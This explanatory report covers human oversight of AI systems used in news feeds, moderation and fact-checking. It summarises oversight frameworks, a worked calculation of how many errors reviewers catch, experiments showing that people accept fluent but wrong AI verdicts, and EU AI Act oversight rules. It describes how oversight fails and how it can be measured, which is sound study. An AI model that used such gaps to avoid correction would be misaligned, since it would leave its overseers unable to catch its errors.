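# Human oversight of AI systems that rank, check and write public information: what the requirement demands in practice

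## What human oversight means, and when it is only nominal

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor the system and can correct, override or stop it. Legislators, platforms and news organisations ask for it where software helps to order news feeds, remove posts, check claims or write articles. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, cites decades of earlier work on how people supervise automation in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production.

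In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a parent in a small town posts that tests have found lead in the water at the local primary school. The post is true, but the social network's software scores it as probable misinformation, and the feed shows it to only a tenth of the people who would otherwise have seen it. Nobody tells the parent. The company's organisation chart names a manager in charge of the ranking system, so the company can truthfully say that the system runs under human oversight.

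To correct this one demotion, the manager would have to learn of it among perhaps millions of other decisions that day. They would have to find out that the post's claim is true, by getting the test results or phoning someone who has them. They would need a control that restores the post's reach, and to use it within a day or two, because hardly anyone looks at the post after that. They would also have to care about correcting the error more than about whatever the company rewards, which might be the weekly count of misinformation suppressed. If any of these conditions is not met, the post stays demoted even though a human is in charge throughout.

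Oversight is nominal when an organisation formally assigns a person to oversee an AI system, but the person cannot, or in practice does not, change its results. Effective oversight measurably reduces the number or severity of the system's harmful errors.

### What there is to oversee

AI does four jobs in public information, and a wrong result looks different in each. A ranking system decides which items people see and in what order. Its mistakes are mostly patterns, such as too little local news, and it is often hard to call a single placement wrong. Removal takes down a particular post or account, while demotion reduces how widely the platform shows it. Someone whose post is removed usually notices and can complain, but someone whose post is demoted may notice only that nobody replied. In fact-checking, software picks out claims worth checking, matches them to checks people have already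 published, or produces its own verdict. An error labels a true statement false or lets a false one through. In writing, AI produces the text itself, from a headline to a whole article. This is probably the easiest of the four jobs for a person to review beforehand, because the text is finite and has a moment of publication.

People can oversee any of these at two levels. In case-level review, a person examines a single output or decision, such as a removed post or an article. In system-level oversight, people set, test and change the rules, goals and thresholds that govern all outputs, without examining each one. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight slightly more finely, into three layers. In the real-time layer, someone halts or changes single outputs before harm occurs. In the systemic layer, developers watch aggregate behaviour and retrain or redesign the system. In the compliance layer,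 officers enforce legal and contractual duties.

People at different levels see different problems. A moderator who looks at one post at a time cannot see that the software removes posts in one dialect twice as often as posts in another, and an engineer who looks only at removal rates will never come across the post about the lead in the school's water. They therefore have to share what they find. The moderator can restore the posts on her own screen, but somebody else has to retrain the classifier, and that person may never hear of the problem unless the organisation has set up a way to report it.

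### In, on and over the loop

The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual terms for these arrangements. A human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate results. But approval turns into rubber-stamping once the volume rises. Monitoring depends on vigilance, which fades, and on alerts, which people learn to ignore. Aggregate review scales well but reveals harm to individuals late. The book describes moderation queues as a typical on-the-loop setting and recommends combining the three according to the stakes, with individual approval kept for the most serious decisions.

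Not everyone uses these terms this way. The 2020 *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* of Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) uses "over the loop" and "on the loop" as two names for the same arrangement, in which a supervisor can take control when something goes wrong. The framework also has a category for systems with no human override, "human-out-of-the-loop". Its example is an online shop that recommends food products, because a bad recommendation there does little harm. A news feed uses much the same technology but can do more harm, for example by hiding a warning about drinking water. Someone who classified the feed by its technology alone could wrongly conclude that it needs no human intervention.

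*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that the metaphor "human in the loop" conveys a sense of safety while obscuring what the human does and achieves, and compares the practice to greenwashing.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, keep the terms but replace the spatial picture with a causal test of whether there would be an output without the person. If the process cannot produce an output without the person's contribution, the person is in the loop, a role Baum and Laux call constitutive and compare to a gate. If the process produces outputs by default and the person can prevent, modify or override them, the person is on the loop, a role they call corrective and compare to a switch. Software that removes a post only after a moderator clicks "confirm" has a gate. Software that removes the post unless a moderator objects within ten minutes has a switch.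 The two screens might look almost identical, but if the moderator doesn't respond, the post stays up in the first system and is removed in the second.

The corrective role also varies by timing. A synchronous overseer can step in before an output takes effect. An asynchronous overseer reads logs or samples afterwards and changes how the system behaves in future. An anticipatory overseer sets limits before the system runs and revises them based on what it does. Demotion is hard to classify this way because it keeps reducing a post's reach for as long as the post circulates. If a reviewer restores the school-water post on the second day, most of its potential audience will already have missed it, but the rest can still see it.

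Baum and Laux conclude that having to approve every output does not by itself make a person an overseer, because approval is a step in the process, whereas oversight is a corrective role. They define an overseer as someone whom the organisation has systematically prepared, and who can consciously monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of people doing such work, adopts their taxonomy and adds that an approval step people complete as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

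This is stricter than ordinary usage. An editor who reads every AI-written article and rejects a third of them is a gate, but most people would say that she oversees the machine. Baum and Laux would allow her to hold both roles, but they warn that combining them invites conflicts of interest and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking). Under either usage, a log of approvals shows that the process required a person, but not whether that person ever affected the outcome.

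### Four conditions on the person

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the view that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. On their account, oversight is effective if and only if the person overseeing the system has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and intentions that fit the role.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant change to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to give influence, such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. In a feed, a moderator might mark the school-water post as accurate and so change its label in one database, while the ranking model uses a different signal and keeps demoting the post. In a fact-check, the reviewer may be able to change the verdict on the website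 but not the label that a platform has already attached to the post.

Organisations often hinder human oversight of the systems they use. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives examples in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups. Advisers had the formal authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Organisations can also limit oversight of a system as a whole. When the British exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied it.

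Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which actions are available and what they would bring about. The knowledge need not be perfect. Someone reviewing a feed lacks it if they see the text of a post but not its score or reach, or never learn that the post was demoted. So does a fact-checker whose screen shows a claim, a machine verdict and a fluent summary, but not the document the verdict is based on. Sterz and colleagues also include social and cultural knowledge, which is important for judging speech. A reviewer who does not know the local slang may be unable to tell a threat from a joke, even with plenty of time.

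Self-control means that the person can decide on a course of action and follow it through. The conditions of the work can take it away. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. For fact-checkers the equivalent is a matching tool that has been right two hundred times in a row. For moderators, exhaustion is the likelier cause: the EDPS describes subcontracted workers who must judge flagged material, some of it violent, within seconds and often without counselling. (Haste also damages epistemic access, since nobody can look up a water test in five seconds.)

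A person overseeing a system has fitting intentions when they want to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to everyone's interests. Work targets and reporting duties can undermine these intentions even when nobody is malicious. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, many employees processed notices without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. A platform that pays moderators by the number of items cleared, or a newsroom that counts fact-checks per shift, creates the same incentive. On reporting duties, Sterz and colleagues note that people who must file a report after every override may leave an output alone when they doubt they could explain the change.

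On this account, the first three conditions are also the conditions for moral responsibility. A moderator who had no working control, or could not have known that the post was true, is therefore not responsible for its demotion, even if the company's documents name them as the overseer. Gaube and colleagues and the EDPS both warn that organisations use such people as scapegoats when systems fail.

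Sterz and colleagues require "sufficient" causal power and "sufficient" knowledge, but they deliberately leave the threshold open because different settings need different amounts. A reviewer might meet all four conditions for the fifty posts she sees each day, on a platform that makes a million decisions. We could call her causal power insufficient for the system as a whole, but the definition does not specify how many posts would be enough, which can only be judged by looking at outcomes.

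### Setting it up and measuring it

Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by its outcome, a reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm. They break the overseer's task into parts that an organisation can check. Monitoring requires that the relevant information is available and that the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention requires that the overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to act, and that a suitable action is feasible at that moment. They supply a template for documenting these conditions and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles revealed that two designated overseers might each leave the work to the other. None of the four trials concerned news or moderation, and a completed template describes the design of the oversight but doesn't show that it works.

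The EDPS paper recommends giving reviewers enough time, training them with examples of the system's failures, and, where time allows, having them make their own judgement before they see the machine's answer. It also describes a technique from airport security in which software inserts fictional threat items into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells screeners immediately whether they spotted each one. A platform could do the same with posts whose correct treatment it already knows, and so measure what share of errors its moderators catch.

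Without such a test, the easily available figures are hard to interpret. An external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS treats this as a reason to ask whether the officers were exercising independent judgement. That is fair, but the figure would be the same if the system were right 95% of the time and the officers caught every mistake. An override rate means little without knowing which overrides were correct. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, lists a more direct measure, the performance of the AI system with and without oversight. The EDPS calls for standard metrics of this kind.

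### An illustrative calculation

A platform can assign reviewers and still leave most errors uncorrected, as an example with invented numbers shows. The platform's software makes 1,000,000 decisions a day about individual posts and gets 2% of them wrong, which is 20,000 errors. Reviewers examine 80,000 decisions chosen at random, or 8% of the total, so they see about 1,600 of the errors. They notice 60% of those, or 960, and the platform carries out 90% of the corrections they ask for. As a result, 864 errors are corrected, or 4.3% of the day's total.

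The general formula is:

share of errors corrected = coverage × detection × authority

Coverage is the share of all errors that reach a reviewer, detection is the share of those that the reviewer notices, and authority is the share of noticed errors that the reviewer can get corrected. Multiplying the three gives the share of all errors that are corrected, which here is 0.08 × 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.0432. This product can't exceed its smallest term, so even if reviewers noticed every error that reached them and could get each one corrected, they would correct only 8% of all errors.

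| Arrangement | Errors that reach a reviewer | Errors corrected | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random review of 80,000 decisions | 1,600 | 864 | 4.3% |
| The same, with detection raised to 90% | 1,600 | 1,296 | 6.5% |
| Random review of 160,000 decisions | 3,200 | 1,728 | 8.6% |
| 80,000 decisions, targeted to contain half of all errors | 10,000 | 5,400 | 27% |

The last row shows the effect of choosing which decisions to review. If the platform can pick 80,000 decisions that contain half of all the errors, for example by selecting those that the software made with low confidence or that the author appealed, the same staff correct more than six times as many errors. Sterz and colleagues list this kind of preselection among the things that help an overseer, and the EDPS recommends more scrutiny for high-risk and low-confidence cases.

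Targeted review, however, finds only the errors that the selection signal picks up, and a classifier that is confidently wrong about a dialect will not flag its own mistakes. So a platform also needs to review some decisions at random, and to allow for the errors that reviewers miss. If 2% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about 200 errors. Reviewers who notice 60% of them would report 120, and the platform would estimate its error rate at 1.2%.

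The formula also leaves out the errors that reviewers introduce. In the random sample, 78,400 of the 80,000 decisions were already correct. If reviewers wrongly reverse just 1% of these, they create 784 new errors, and the net benefit of review falls from 864 corrections to 80. With targeted review, the same rate of wrongful reversal creates 700 new errors against 5,400 corrections, for a net benefit of 4,700.

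Changes to the system can reduce errors as much as reviewing individual cases does. If engineers lower the error rate from 2% to 1.9% by adjusting a threshold, they prevent 1,000 errors a day, more than the random reviewers correct. But engineers need to know which threshold to adjust, and much of that knowledge comes from people who have looked at individual cases.

The calculation gives every error equal weight, which is easy to change, for instance by weighting each error by the number of people it affects. The calculation also depends on everyone agreeing on what an error is. That assumption is reasonable for mistaken removals but poor for ranking, where people disagree about what a good order would be.

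### Five questions to ask of any system

An organisation that claims human oversight of a system should be able to answer five questions about it.

1. Who oversees it? The answer should identify people with the time, the training and a reason to do the work well, and should make clear whether they review cases or govern the system.
2. What do they see? A reviewer might see every output, a random sample, a targeted queue or only the complaints, and might or might not see the evidence behind the machine's result.
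3. What can they change? They may have power over one post, over the rule that produced the decision, or over nothing that affects the result.
4. When can they change it? A correction before publication protects everyone, while one that comes a week later mostly protects the archive.
5. What record proves it? A job title or a training certificate shows that the organisation assigned somebody. Evidence of effect would be a log of outputs that people changed, with a check on whether the changes were right, or a test of how many known errors the reviewers caught. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, set the cheapness of checklists against the expense of such tests, and they warn that without concrete, testable standards virtually any arrangement could pass as compliant.

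## Do people catch the machine's mistakes? Experiments on checking AI verdicts

The calculation above assumed that reviewers notice 60% of the errors that reach them. Researchers have measured how often people notice errors by showing them an AI verdict and asking them to judge claims, headlines or posts. Overall scores from these experiments can mislead, because an AI that is usually right will raise people's average accuracy even if they accept every one of its mistakes. The relevant cases for oversight are therefore those where the AI was wrong.

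### Two early experiments

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people paid to do small online tasks to judge whether claims were true or false. The claims were hard because their writers had tried to fool other players in a game based on Wikipedia. Participants were split into five groups of 16, and each person judged 20 claims. One group saw only the claim. A second also saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation, a third saw the claim with ten Wikipedia passages, a fourth saw it with a pair of ChatGPT explanations arguing for and against it, and a fifth saw it with both the passages and the single explanation. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table splits the claims by that verdict for every group, including those that never saw it.

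| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages plus the single explanation | 87% | 43% |

Averaged over all claims, the single explanation raised accuracy from 59% to 74%, about as much as the passages did (73%), and people needed one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But where ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. The 35% comes from only about 70 judgements (16 people, with four or five wrong explanations each), so the exact figure is uncertain.

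*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with 2,159 Americans and 40 political headlines, half of them true. About half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest whether they would share it. In both groups, some saw the headlines alone, some saw a ChatGPT fact-check under each one, some could click a button to see it, and some saw a fact-check by a human. The researchers measured discernment, which for belief is the percentage of true headlines that people believe minus the percentage of false ones they believe.

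ChatGPT's fact-checks did not improve discernment. Among people who had to see them it was 4.5 points lower than without help, a difference that could be chance. Belief in true headlines that ChatGPT had called false fell by 12.75 points, and belief in false headlines that it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points. (It never called a false headline true, so the experiment could not measure the effect of that mistake.)

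The human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points. They gave a clear verdict on every headline, whereas ChatGPT confirmed only 3 of the 20 true ones, hedged on 13 and called 4 false. The researchers also recruited the human-check group a year after the others. Greater trust in humans probably does not explain the gain, since the researchers did not tell participants who had written the human checks.

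### Newer models

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information...* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two studies of a chatbot that used GPT-5.1 with live web search. In these studies, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with the chatbot, and rated it again. The researchers gave the chatbot a left-leaning or right-leaning slant, which made little difference to its influence. The chatbot labelled 80% to 91% of headlines correctly, depending on its slant and on whether the headlines were true.

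When the chatbot's verdict was right, trust in true headlines rose by 0.93 points in one study and 1.09 in the other, and trust in false headlines fell by 0.78 and 0.85. When the verdict was wrong, trust in true headlines fell by 0.96 and 1.02, and trust in false headlines rose by 0.45 and 0.27. People resisted somewhat when the chatbot called a false headline true, but when it called a true one false, they lost about as much trust as a correct verdict would have added. There was no group without a chatbot, so part of the change may come from rating the same headline twice, though that alone would be unlikely to make trust follow the verdict.

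The chatbot tested by He and colleagues helped, while the one in DeVerna's experiment did not. They suspect this is because theirs could search the web, the headlines were recent, and people could question it instead of reading a screenshot. A better model seems to leave the average reader better informed, since most of its verdicts are right, but it doesn't seem to make readers much better at noticing the wrong ones.

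Other recent experiments come closer to the reviewer's job of accepting or rejecting an output. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight claims, each with a verdict from a small open model and two evidence documents they could click to open. Participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research. They used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones.

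Suppose a newsroom's fact-checking tool is right 90% of the time and its reviewers behave like these participants. Out of 1,000 verdicts, they would hold back 64 of the 100 wrong ones and 239 of the 900 right ones. The error rate among the verdicts they let through would fall from 10% to about 5%, but the newsroom would have 303 extra investigations to do, nearly four fifths of them unnecessary. This estimate is probably optimistic, because half the verdicts in the experiment were wrong, and people are likely to be more alert when half the verdicts are wrong than when one in ten is.

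*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared nine forms of AI help with no help, using about 72 people for each. Participants checked sentences from the answers of Google's chatbot, Gemini. On 280 sentences where the AI fact-checker had low confidence, it was right about 60% of the time, and unaided people were right about 69% of the time. When people saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict together, their accuracy rose from 71% to 86% on the sentences it had judged correctly. On those it had misjudged, their accuracy fell significantly below the unaided level of 61.5%. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

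### Why an explanation can lower people's guard

An explanation gives people reasons they can check, which a bare "false" does not, but a language model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong verdict too. Some participants told Si and colleagues that the explanations looked convincing, especially those with quotations, even where the quotations or the reasoning were wrong. Others said they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted ChatGPT. Participants spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones.

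People who caught a wrong explanation mostly noticed that it contradicted itself. For instance, ChatGPT called it false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then explained that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A reader can spot that without knowing anything about Hughes. But only outside evidence will expose a wrong explanation that is consistent, and newer models presumably contradict themselves less often.

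Explanations can also lead people to read less of the evidence. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, 83% of people who got no explanation opened all the evidence documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who got one. The explanations did not measurably increase people's use of wrong verdicts, perhaps because the evidence was only a click away and most people opened at least some of it. However, *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a study of people vetting AI-generated answers against source documents, found that explanations by a language model sped people up but made them rely on the AI too much, particularly when the answers were long. Retrieved passages also sped people up, and their accuracy stayed about as good as with the full document.

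Reviewers can have good reason to defer to the tool, even though they are there to catch its mistakes. If the tool is right nine times out of ten and a proper check takes two and a half minutes, a reviewer paid by the item loses money by checking.

### Tests of remedies

People who commit to an answer before they see the AI's have a view of their own to compare it with. Jain and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that this can reduce over-reliance. But everyone in the GPT-5.1 studies rated the headlines first, and wrong verdicts still influenced them.

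People may be too reluctant to change their minds when an AI disagrees with them. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed over 41,000 judgements from ten existing datasets, which included news headlines, deepfakes and medical images. People kept their correct initial judgement 80% of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted it, but switched only 34% of the time when the AI was right and they were wrong.

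Berger and colleagues propose keeping the judgements separate. A person and the AI each decide without seeing the other's answer, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. In simulations on the same data, this method was 4.45 points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. Where the AI was wrong, the method was 11.9 points less accurate, because people often make mistakes on the same cases as the AI. The tiebreaker sided against a wrong AI only 47% of the time. The method also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. An organisation that wants the most correct decisions should consider it, but one that wants people to catch the AI's errors might do better to show them the AI's advice.

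In the experiment by Si and colleagues, showing people explanations for and against a claim raised their accuracy by 21 points where ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it by 14 points where ChatGPT was right. At those rates, showing both sides improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than 40% of the time.

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, found a much better trade-off between catching the AI's errors and following its correct advice. They asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts on an imitation social network and to choose the section of German law that each post broke. A third had no AI help, a third saw one suggested section with a reason, and a third saw arguments for and against several sections. Everyone with AI help saw one case where the AI was correct and one with a planted error. On the planted errors, 74%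 of people who saw arguments for and against chose the right section, compared with 46% of those who saw a single suggestion. On the correct cases, 82% and 87% did, a difference that could be due to chance. If that difference is real, showing arguments for and against leads to more correct choices overall than a single suggestion when the AI is wrong in more than about one case in seven.

People took about half a minute longer per decision with the balanced arguments. The arguments helped most with near misses, where the AI suggested a plausible but wrong section. These errors also misled people most. The arguments did not improve the reasons people wrote for their reports. In the DeepMind experiment, a similar "debate" between two opposing AI outputs neither helped nor misled people, possibly because people ignored it.

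**Showing uncertainty.** People respond to confidence scores. In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants used 63% of high-certainty verdicts and 47% of low-certainty ones. This only helps if the score tracks accuracy, which it did not in that experiment because the researchers had deliberately made right and wrong verdicts equally common at both levels. Explaining in words why the system was uncertain made no significant difference. An "unsure" verdict can also increase belief in false headlines, as it did in a study by DeVerna and colleagues. With GPT-5.1, the verdict "unverifiable" lowered trust in true headlines by 0.63 points in one study and raised it by 0.19 in the other.

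A more promising use of uncertainty is to decide which cases people see. Jain and colleagues sent the 15% of sentences the AI was least certain about to people and let the AI decide the rest alone. Accuracy over all sentences was 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for people alone. It rose to 91.3% when the people also saw the AI's evidence but not its reasoning or verdict. These figures use the majority vote of several people per sentence, which takes more work than a single review. The method also leaves the AI's confident mistakes unchecked.

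**Showing the evidence without the verdict** was the only one of the nine forms of help tested at DeepMind that helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Accuracy was 79% when the AI was right, against 71% unaided, and 64% when it was wrong, against 61.5% unaided. After more practice, people's unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75% to 83%, and the evidence no longer helped on the difficult ones. Showing these practised people the AI's full output, with its confidence score, made them less accurate than giving them no help. A newsroom that tests a tool on new recruits could easily misjudge how it would affect experienced staff.

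A platform could also plant errors to test its own reviewers, much as airport software inserts fictional threats. Langer and colleagues suggest a similar test for legal compliance, which is to let overseers monitor a system for a set period and record whether they detect its bad outputs and override them correctly. It is unclear how often an organisation would have to repeat the test when the software or staff change.

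Planting a few errors early in a task may not be enough to keep reviewers alert. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of people correcting AI labels on tables of emissions data, varied how accurate the AI was on the first three screens. This made no difference to how people handled the next seven. None of these experiments tested the immediate feedback that airport screeners get.

### Green's objection

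Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that oversight rules can legitimise flawed systems. The rules expect people to check the algorithm's output. People can't do this reliably, but their presence makes the system look safe enough to use.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an essay on the psychology of oversight, questions whether doctors who are right 80% of the time could tell which answers to reject from a diagnostic system that is right 90% of the time. It also reports that a growing number of studies indicate people feel more comfortable with AI decisions when a human is involved. A patient may trust a diagnosis more because a doctor approved it, even if the approval made it no more accurate.

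The essay attributes failures of oversight to poor design, and recommends that organisations decide what the human is there to do and then provide suitable software, training and working conditions. The experiment on illegal posts is the best evidence for this view. The AI made the same planted errors in both groups, and changing the screen raised the share of people who got the answer right from 46% to 74%. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) also reports a gain from careful design in a legal setting, where help with citations made human reviewers 5.3 percentage points more accurate than they were alone.

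When reviewers in *Bias in the Loop* had to supply the right label after rejecting the AI's, they made fewer corrections and missed more errors. This fits the earlier worry of Sterz and colleagues about overseers who must file a report after every override. But the reviewers' overall accuracy was slightly higher with this extra step (68% against 66%), because they also changed fewer correct labels.

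A good deal of evidence still supports Green's pessimism. Even with the better screen, a quarter of people got the planted cases wrong. On the claims that ChatGPT misjudged, people with no help were right about half the time, as they would be by guessing, and Wikipedia passages raised this only to 54%. A better software layout won't make reviewers effective overseers if they don't know the answer and can't find it.

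These results suggest that oversight can work, but that requiring human review achieves little on its own. Both the 46% screen and the 74% screen would satisfy a rule that only requires a person to review the output. The experiments do not test Green's further claim that such rules lead governments to adopt systems they would otherwise reject.

### From crowdworkers to professionals

Most of the participants were crowdworkers, who had a few minutes per item and no professional stake in the answer. A fact-checker can phone the school about its water test, and an editor may know that a source is unreliable. But professional moderators also face volumes and fatigue that a half-hour online study does not reproduce. The improvement with practice at DeepMind suggests that experience matters, but we can't predict from it how a particular moderation team would perform.

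Laboratory error rates also differ from those in real use, which depend on the model and on what people ask it. In two of these experiments the AI was wrong in half the cases, by design, and in the experiment with Wikipedia claims it was wrong in about a fifth of the cases. The newest model named in these experiments is GPT-5.1, which stronger models have since replaced. If the newer models' mistakes are rarer and more plausible, people may catch a smaller share of them.

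Finally, experimenters choose claims with known answers, which real posts often lack. *Fact-check?* (2026) describes a comparison in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3, a version of the chatbot built into the social network X, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. *Asking Grok* (2026) puts Grok's agreement with professionals at about 54%, citing Renault, Mosleh and Rand. When professionals disagree this often, we can't just count the AI's errors and how many of them a reviewer caught. The catch rates above are therefore a better guide to plain factual mistakes, such as a wrong verdict on the school's lead test, than to disputes over whether a post is misleading.

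## The EU AI Act's oversight standard and why most news feeds fall outside it

The European Union's AI Act requires more than having a person look at an AI system's output. Article 14 lists what a system's overseers must be able to do, and Article 26 describes the people an organisation must appoint to oversee it. But both articles apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which do not include the software that orders most people's news.

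### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 mainly applies to providers, the companies that develop a system and put it on the market. They must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it during use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Providers can build them into the software, specify them for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or both.

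The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
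5. intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

The first and third of these correspond to what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and the last two to causal power. Awareness of automation bias covers a small part of what they call self-control. Article 14 does not address the overseer's intentions, so a provider could fully comply with it while the deployer pays reviewers by the number of items they clear.

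Article 14 generally requires only what Baum and Laux call a switch, so a person need not approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, which requires what they call a gate: two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Legislators can waive this requirement for policing and border control.

The article also sets no figure for how many errors overseers should catch. Technical standards could set one, and a company that follows the official standards can presume that it complies with the law. But the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date. The Commission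 also has to write guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. For now, providers have no official test of whether their oversight is good enough.

### The five powers applied to a feed

Suppose Article 14 did apply to a social network's feed, and 100 million people each opened it ten times a day. The software would produce a billion rankings daily. Reviewing each one for ten seconds would take about 350,000 people working eight-hour days, while reviewing one in 10,000 would take about 35. Most of the useful oversight would therefore have to work on samples or on the system as a whole.

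Monitoring suits a feed well. Staff can track how much local news people see, whether posts in one dialect lose reach, or whether a new version of the model has doubled one political party's reach overnight. They can do this without looking at anyone's individual feed, but they have to decide beforehand what would count as an anomaly.

Interpreting a ranking is harder. A reviewer can interpret a misinformation score of 0.83 if the platform has measured how often posts with that score turn out to be false. But a post may come seventh in one person's feed and fortieth in another's because of hundreds of signals about each person's past behavior. Even with a complete explanation of those signals, a reviewer couldn't tell whether seventh was the right place.

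Automation bias is mainly a danger where a machine advises a person who then decides, so it is less of a concern for a feed, which goes straight to the user. It can still affect moderators who judge flagged posts, and a manager who sees the weekly misinformation count fall and doesn't ask whether the classifier is right. Being aware of the bias may not help them much, since in *Bias in the Loop* early mistakes by the AI did not make people more careful.

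Overriding a single ranking achieves almost nothing, because the user scrolls past it within a minute. But staff can usefully override the score attached to a post, because the software reuses that score every time it builds a feed. If someone cleared the misinformation score on the post about lead in the school's water, the post would rise in every feed from then on. The power to override therefore makes sense for posts, accounts and topics, provided that a complaint or a sample brings the right ones to staff's attention.

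It is unclear what a safe state would be for a feed after someone presses the stop button. A blank screen would hide the school's water test along with everything else. Switching off the misinformation classifier would restore that post, but also the false ones it was rightly holding back. The obvious fallback is a feed of followed accounts in date order, though accounts that post every few minutes would dominate it. A platform would have to choose and test its fallback before an emergency, and decide who may switch to it.

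### Article 26 and the later start date

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

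For a feed, authority would probably be the hardest of these requirements to meet, because somebody would need the power to halt a ranking change that was bringing in advertising revenue. The logs would help an inspector, but they would show people's corrections only if the software recorded them.

These oversight requirements are not yet binding. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include those connected with elections. The stated reasons are that standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up. The wording of the two oversight articles, 14 and 26, did not change. The list of amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) goes from Article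 11 to Article 17 and from Article 25 to Article 27.

Most systems already on the market by the new date will stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. A company that launches a voter advice tool in November 2027 could therefore run it unchanged for years without meeting Article 14.

Article 4 of the Act, on AI literacy, applies even to companies that run ordinary news feeds, because it covers every provider and deployer of an AI system, whatever the risk class. The Omnibus weakened this duty, so companies must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

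### How feeds dropped out of the high-risk list

In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a version of the AI Act that put some feeds on the high-risk list. It covered the recommender systems that very large social media platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) use to recommend their users' posts. The same version added AI systems for influencing elections. After negotiations with the member states' governments, the final Act kept the election entry as point 8(b) of Annex III but dropped the entry on recommender systems.

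Point 8(b) covers AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. It excludes tools whose output voters never encounter directly, such as software for scheduling rallies.

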